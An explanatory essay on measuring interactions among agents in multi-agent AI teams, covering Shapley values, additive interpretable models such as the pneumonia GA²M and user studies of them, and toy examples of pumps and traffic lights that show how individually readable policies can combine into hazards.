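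*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests for interaction directly. It compares the joint payoff of each of six mixed pairs of models with the sum of their solo payoffs, and finds that the joint payoff is lower on most of 32 tasks. In one pair, GPT-5 has an average solo payoff of 0.932 and a Shapley value of 0.668. For a pair, the Shapley value is the solo payoff plus half the interaction, so the interaction is 2 × (0.668 − 0.932) = −0.528. The interaction could be negative even if the models worked well together. If scores cannot exceed 1, two models that each score 0.9 alone must have a negative interaction.

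Other papers also measure relations between agents. *Det-MASO* (2026) computes the exact Shapley interaction index for each pair of agents in a trained team that generates signals for financial portfolios. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to measure synergy between language models, without dividing up a reward.

### When one number is enough

Each agent's reward has to be a single number, so any scheme that rewards agents individually must divide the interaction between them. The Shapley value does this by explicit rules. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to redistribute rewards between self-interested language models, so that each has a reason to cooperate. The Shapley value can also reveal indirect help. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), the system seldom chose a small model to produce the final answer on coding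 tasks, but the model still had a relatively high Shapley value because it also judged other agents' proposals and added to a shared memory.

Each training update to an agent requires only one number. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own output, so a good contribution signal helps by reducing noise. They tested this on teams answering mathematics problems, where the system picks one agent's answer and the reward depends only on that answer. With nine agents, those trained on an estimate of their removal contribution beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, there was no clear difference. The nine agents worked separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the signal helps when agents interact.

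Cost is another reason to use single numbers. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that rerunning altered teams of language models is expensive and unstable. In Lu and colleagues' tests, removing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that evaluate many groups. With ten agents, removing one at a time requires running 11 versions of the team, while computing an exact Shapley value requires up to 1,024.

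Removal scores are enough to decide which single agent to drop, but not which two. In the redundant team both agents score zero, and dropping both loses everything. Testing every pair as well would raise the number of versions for ten agents from 11 to 56, and would give each pair's interaction within the full team:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\}).$$

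For the two redundant robots, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is a reason to keep at least one of them.

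## Does reading every term mean understanding the team?

In principle, someone can read every term of an additive model. To conclude that this person then understands a team of agents built from such models, one has to accept five premises:

1. The plotted terms are the whole model.
2. The terms are unique, so another good fit would give the same plots.
3. The inputs mean something to the reader.
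4. The interactions that the sum leaves out are small where it matters.
5. The team's behaviour follows from its members' rules.

### The plots as the whole model

*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the plots of an additive model describe exactly how it computes a prediction. The best-known example of why this is useful comes from a 1990s research project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

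The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk fell below average. A hospital that sent them home based on the prediction of low risk would have put them in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they didn't know what else the networks had got wrong, so they chose logistic regression.

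In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a GA²M to data from 14,199 of these patients, with a term for each of 46 inputs and for ten pairs of inputs, which were plotted as heat maps. The asthma plot clearly showed the misleading effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients got earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed the problem with chest pain because the old rule-based system had learned no rules about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk.

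The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the opaque ones. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. An editor could repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it by hand.

Doctors can spot the error in the plot only because they know that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. The plot shows asthma patients' risk under the care they were getting at the time, much as a robot's term in a value-decomposition network shows the value of its action given its teammates' current behavior. Few people have equally firm expectations about what a robot's term should look like.

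### How well people read the plots

People can miss what is in a plot even when it shows everything. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used the plots of an additive model, and five used SHAP, which uses scores based on Shapley values to explain a more complex model after it has been trained. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by setting the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike in the predictions at that age.

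Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One user of the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people who saw the additive model's plots read them more accurately and with less mental effort than people who saw SHAP plots. This favours models that are interpretable by construction. But some participants in both groups saw plots with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but rated it about equally ready for use. Across both tools, only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis of a single-input plot measures.

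Experience seems to make people more cautious. In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices work with SHAP plots. The novices let the plots guide their exploration and risked relying on them too much, while the experts used them selectively to test their own hypotheses. The novices still answered slightly more questions about the model correctly (81% compared with 74%) because they studied the plots more thoroughly.

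People who know the subject can read a model's plots fairly well with little training. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, showed 12 doctors eight curves and heat maps from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute video, the doctors read off values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly, where guessing would give 50%. However, they hardly agreed on which terms the model should keep, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that some doctors accepted only terms that matched their medical knowledge, while others accepted most terms and planned to treat the predictions with caution.

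It is harder to work out what a model will do than to read one curve. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, found that skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the output of small logistic regression models from their weights. Those models have only straight lines. For curves, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 plots on a nine-point scale. The number of peaks and troughs explained 86% of the variation in the average ratings. Their formula,

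$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1 + \text{peaks and troughs}),$$

gives 4.4 for a curve with six peaks and troughs and 7.1 for one with 50. The participants looked at unlabelled plots and rated the effort of each one, so the formula gives no estimate for combining the 99 curves of the supply-chain policy.

Nobody can read the whole of a model with thousands of terms. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that raised the risk most. One of these patients had a predicted probability of 0.93, compared with 0.09 for the average patient. The six terms add 1.49 to the log-odds, which is only 30% of the total difference of about 4.95. A reader can get some idea from them of why this patient is at risk, mainly because of frequent earlier admissions, but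 could not use them to predict the model's output.

All these studies used a model with a single output. To predict what a team will do, a reader would have to combine the outputs of several policies and follow them over time. None of the studies tested whether readers can do this.

### Other curves that fit as well

The curves may not be unique because of concurvity. This matters to anyone who uses them to learn about the environment or expects the next agent to have similar curves.

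Readers often fail to notice when a model's terms contain overlapping information. Kaur and colleagues' data included education twice, as a category and as a number. A fit can split the effect between the two, so that each looks less important than education really is. Only three of the 11 data scientists in the study noticed the duplication. Hegselmann and colleagues had similar trouble with a consciousness scale, because their model used both the total score and its components. They concluded that readers have to interpret such curves as a group, which undermines the idea of reading a model term by term.

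Correlated inputs also complicate repairs. The pneumonia model has a separate term for wheezing, which is common in people with asthma. If the fit assigned part of the asthma effect to wheezing, deleting the asthma term leaves that part in place. Retraining the model without asthma as an input may shift more of the effect to wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs would change the other curves.

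One solution is to let experts choose among many good models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a tool for this, but leaves open how a person could take in the many possible selections of inputs. The number of options grows quickly for teams. If each of four agents has five equally good sets of curves, there are 625 possible teams, and they may behave differently in situations that were rare in training.

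### Inputs that mean something

People can understand a curve only if they know what its horizontal axis measures. A robot's battery charge is clear, but the utilities in NA²Q and the 16 numbers that summarise an Atari screen are not, even though their curves or coefficients are just as easy to display.

Readers can also misinterpret familiar inputs. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120, but the model's curve still covers this range, so a reader might think the model had learned how normal heart rates affect risk. Caruana and colleagues discovered the gap because the curve had an odd shape.

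Concept bottlenecks are supposed to replace obscure inputs with meaningful ones. In Ge and colleagues' mixer, a network estimates the probability that each of 16 concepts is active, and the joint value is a weighted sum with one term per concept. The mixer performed well on StarCraft maps, but none of the 16 concepts has a name. The researchers plotted one concept alongside the agents' health, position and distance from enemies, leaving readers to infer what it represents.

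Ge and colleagues also propose that experts correct the concepts. If the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows that it is active, the expert can set the probability to 1. To do that, the expert has to know what the concept means. A correction after training would also not change the agents' behaviour, because the concepts are part of the mixer and each agent acts on its own utilities.

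### Interactions that average accuracy hides

The ten heat maps raised the pneumonia model's AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858, so a developer who wanted a simpler model might leave them out. But one of them shows that among patients with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. Without this heat map, both groups would share one age curve. Most patients are between 60 and 90, so a large error for young people with cancer would barely change the average accuracy.

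Training a team can make the important combinations rare, as with the two robots whose log contained no case of both fetching. An additive model may then fit well because the agents coordinate.

### Two pumps and a traffic light

Agents can be dangerous in combination even if each one's policy is fully readable. Suppose two pumps each refill their own tank and share a circuit that can carry 10 units of power. Each pump draws 6 units when its tank is less than 30% full and nothing otherwise. Each policy is a single curve with one step, and its only input, the tank's level, has a clear meaning. With only one input, the policy has no interactions to leave out. But when both tanks are low, the pumps draw 12 units and overload the circuit.

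Someone who read either rule, or tested each pump alone, would not find the overload. The total draw is the sum of the two curves. The interaction comes from the circuit's limit, which is exceeded only when both tanks are low.

The rules don't determine how often the circuit overloads either. If each tank is low 10% of the time, independently of the other, the circuit overloads 1% of the time. If both tanks always run low together, for instance in dry weather, it overloads 10% of the time, even though the pumps' policies are the same.

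Correlation can also prevent harm. At a crossing with a traffic light, two cars each go half the time but never together. Describing each car separately would give only its probability of going, 1/2. Two cars that decided by flipping separate coins would fit the same descriptions, but they would collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. Game theorists call the arrangement with the light a *correlated equilibrium* if each driver does best by obeying the light when the other driver does.

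On average, one car goes per step with either the light or the coins. As with the two ride-hailing drivers, linking the agents' choices doesn't change an expected total that is a sum over agents, but it does change the number of collisions, which depends on the two cars' choices together.

If the cars' policies include the light as an input, a reader can see the rule "go on green" and then needs to know only that the light is never green in both directions. Trained agents may coordinate through a less obvious signal, such as the time step or something they both saw earlier. If the plots average over that signal, each agent appears to act at random.

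### Analysing the rules together

Someone who favours readable policies can reply that nothing in these examples is hidden. The rules, the circuit's limit and the timing of the light fully determine what happens, and simple rules are easy to simulate or verify together. Each tank is either low or not, so the two pumps have only four cases, one of which is the overload. Ten pumps have 1,024 cases, which a computer can check almost instantly.

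Additive policies also allow a shortcut, because a policy's output can't exceed its constant plus the highest point of each of its curves. Adding these limits across all the agents gives a limit on their total. For the two pumps, this is 6 + 6 = 12, which is above 10, so the check detects the danger. If the limit were below 10, the circuit would be safe whatever the agents observed. The check can raise a false alarm, because the inputs that produce the maxima may never occur together. For curves made of steps, the check takes very little computation, whereas finding a tight limit for a large neural network can take a great deal.

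This is a good reason to use additive policies, but it supports a weaker premise than the original. The team's behaviour follows from its members' rules and an accurate model of the environment, but someone still has to work out the consequences. Whoever runs the check must also know what to look for, because the pumps' curves contain no sign that the circuit needs checking. The shortcut also covers only one step, so it would not reveal a strategy that takes many steps, like the supply-chain agent's.

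### Checks on a trained team

Experiments on the team can show whether its members interact, even if nobody has predicted how. One check asks how much of the variation in the team's return a sum with one term per agent leaves unexplained. Suppose that an engineer runs the two pumps in every combination of on and off, where "on" means that a pump follows its policy, and gets these average daily returns:

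| | Pump 2 off | Pump 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 off | 0 | 40 |
| Pump 1 on | 40 | 20 |

The mean return is 25. Turning on either pump raises the average return from 20 to 30, so each main effect is ±5. The mixed difference is 20 − 40 − 40 + 0 = −60, so the interaction is ±15. The total variance is 25 + 25 + 225 = 275, and the additive model leaves 225 of it, or 82%, unexplained. The team earns 40 with one pump on and 20 with both, so someone who looked only at the main effects would turn on both pumps and get half the best return.

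Returns vary from run to run, so a difference could be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each cell of the table averages $m$ independent runs, the mixed difference has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With $\sigma = 50$ and 100 runs per cell, the standard error is 10, so a mixed difference of −60 is clearly a real effect. With ten runs per cell, the standard error is 32 and the result is doubtful. Noise also adds to the unexplained variance, so one should compare that variance with what noise alone would produce.

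The engineer has to set the combinations of actions deliberately, because logs of normal operation may not contain them all. At the crossing, suppose the team's reward is 1 if one car goes alone, −10 if both go and collide, and 0 if both wait. While the light works, one car goes at every step, so the reward is always 1 and the log contains no evidence of an interaction. Forcing all four combinations in a simulator gives a mixed difference of −10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −12. This interaction does no harm while the light works, but if the light failed, both cars could go and collide.

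In larger teams, the two checks complement each other. The unexplained variance includes interactions among any number of agents but doesn't show which agents are involved. Mixed differences identify interacting pairs, but their averages can miss a three-way interaction such as parity. Both checks can miss rare events. If the two tanks are never low together during the test runs, the pumps will seem independent.

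### Trees and trained networks

A decision tree can represent interactions that a sum can't, because it can test one input after another. For example, a two-level tree could run a pump only if its tank is low and the other pump is off. But if each pump has its own tree, a reader still has to consider both trees together. If both tanks are low and both pumps are off, both pumps start at the same moment and the circuit overloads.

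Trees can also be much longer than the equivalent curves. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains how to convert an additive model with step-shaped curves into a tree with at most one level per input. Three curves with ten steps each have 30 steps to read, while the tree can have up to 1,000 endpoints. People also seem to find a tree's rules harder to recall and apply than linear weights. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reproduced this finding in *Rules or Weights?* with a cognitive model of how people use explanations.

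Researchers have adapted trees to teams in at least two ways. MAVIPER (Milani and colleagues, 2022) trains one tree per agent to imitate a trained network, and grows the trees together so that each reflects the other agents' likely actions. MIXRTs, from some of the same researchers as NA²Q, gives each agent a tree with a memory and combines the agents' values in a weighted sum, which has the same limit as VDN's. In both methods, each tree describes one agent. Growing the trees together may make an overload less likely, but the reader still can't see the overload in any single tree.

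To examine trained networks directly, Poupart and colleagues suggest techniques such as *activation patching*, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one situation into another and measures how the output changes. This could reveal that two agents coordinate through a signal nobody had listed as an input, as with the hidden traffic light. It would not reveal the pumps' overload, because the circuit's limit is not inside either network. Finding that would still require studying the agents together in their environment.

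### Teams of language models

A language model's input is a long text in which the effect of each word depends on the words around it. This leaves no short list of named inputs to plot, so the additive policies of the earlier sections don't carry over to language-model agents. People can read the instructions such an agent receives, but the instructions aren't the whole policy, because the model may misread or ignore them.

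The pump problem also arises when one agent can read customer records and another can send email. Neither can leak the records alone, but the two together can, and a reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately would approve both. The traffic-light problem can arise when one model writes answers and another reviews them. Suppose each makes mistakes on 20% of questions. Both are wrong on 4% of questions if their mistakes are independent, and on 20% if they always fail on the same ones. Separate accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases.

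Researchers can also measure interactions between the parts of such a team, treating each design choice as an input. Suppose a team has either a weak or a strong planner, with or without a reviewer, and solves these shares of a set of tasks:

| | No reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 60% | 75% |
| Strong planner | 80% | 82% |

The reviewer adds 15 percentage points to the weak planner's result but only 2 to the strong planner's, so the mixed difference is −13 points. It is also negative in log-odds (−0.56), so an additive model with a logit link would not fit the table exactly either. The standard error of the −13-point difference is about 4 points with 400 separate tasks per cell, but about 9 with only 100 tasks, in which case the interaction could be due to chance.

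*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach on a larger scale, fitting a regression with interaction terms to the performance of many combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. It finds that extra agents help less, or even do harm, when a single agent already performs well on the task. This can help a developer decide whether to use a team. But the regression's terms describe general properties of teams and tasks, so they can't show which two agents in a particular team interfere with each other.
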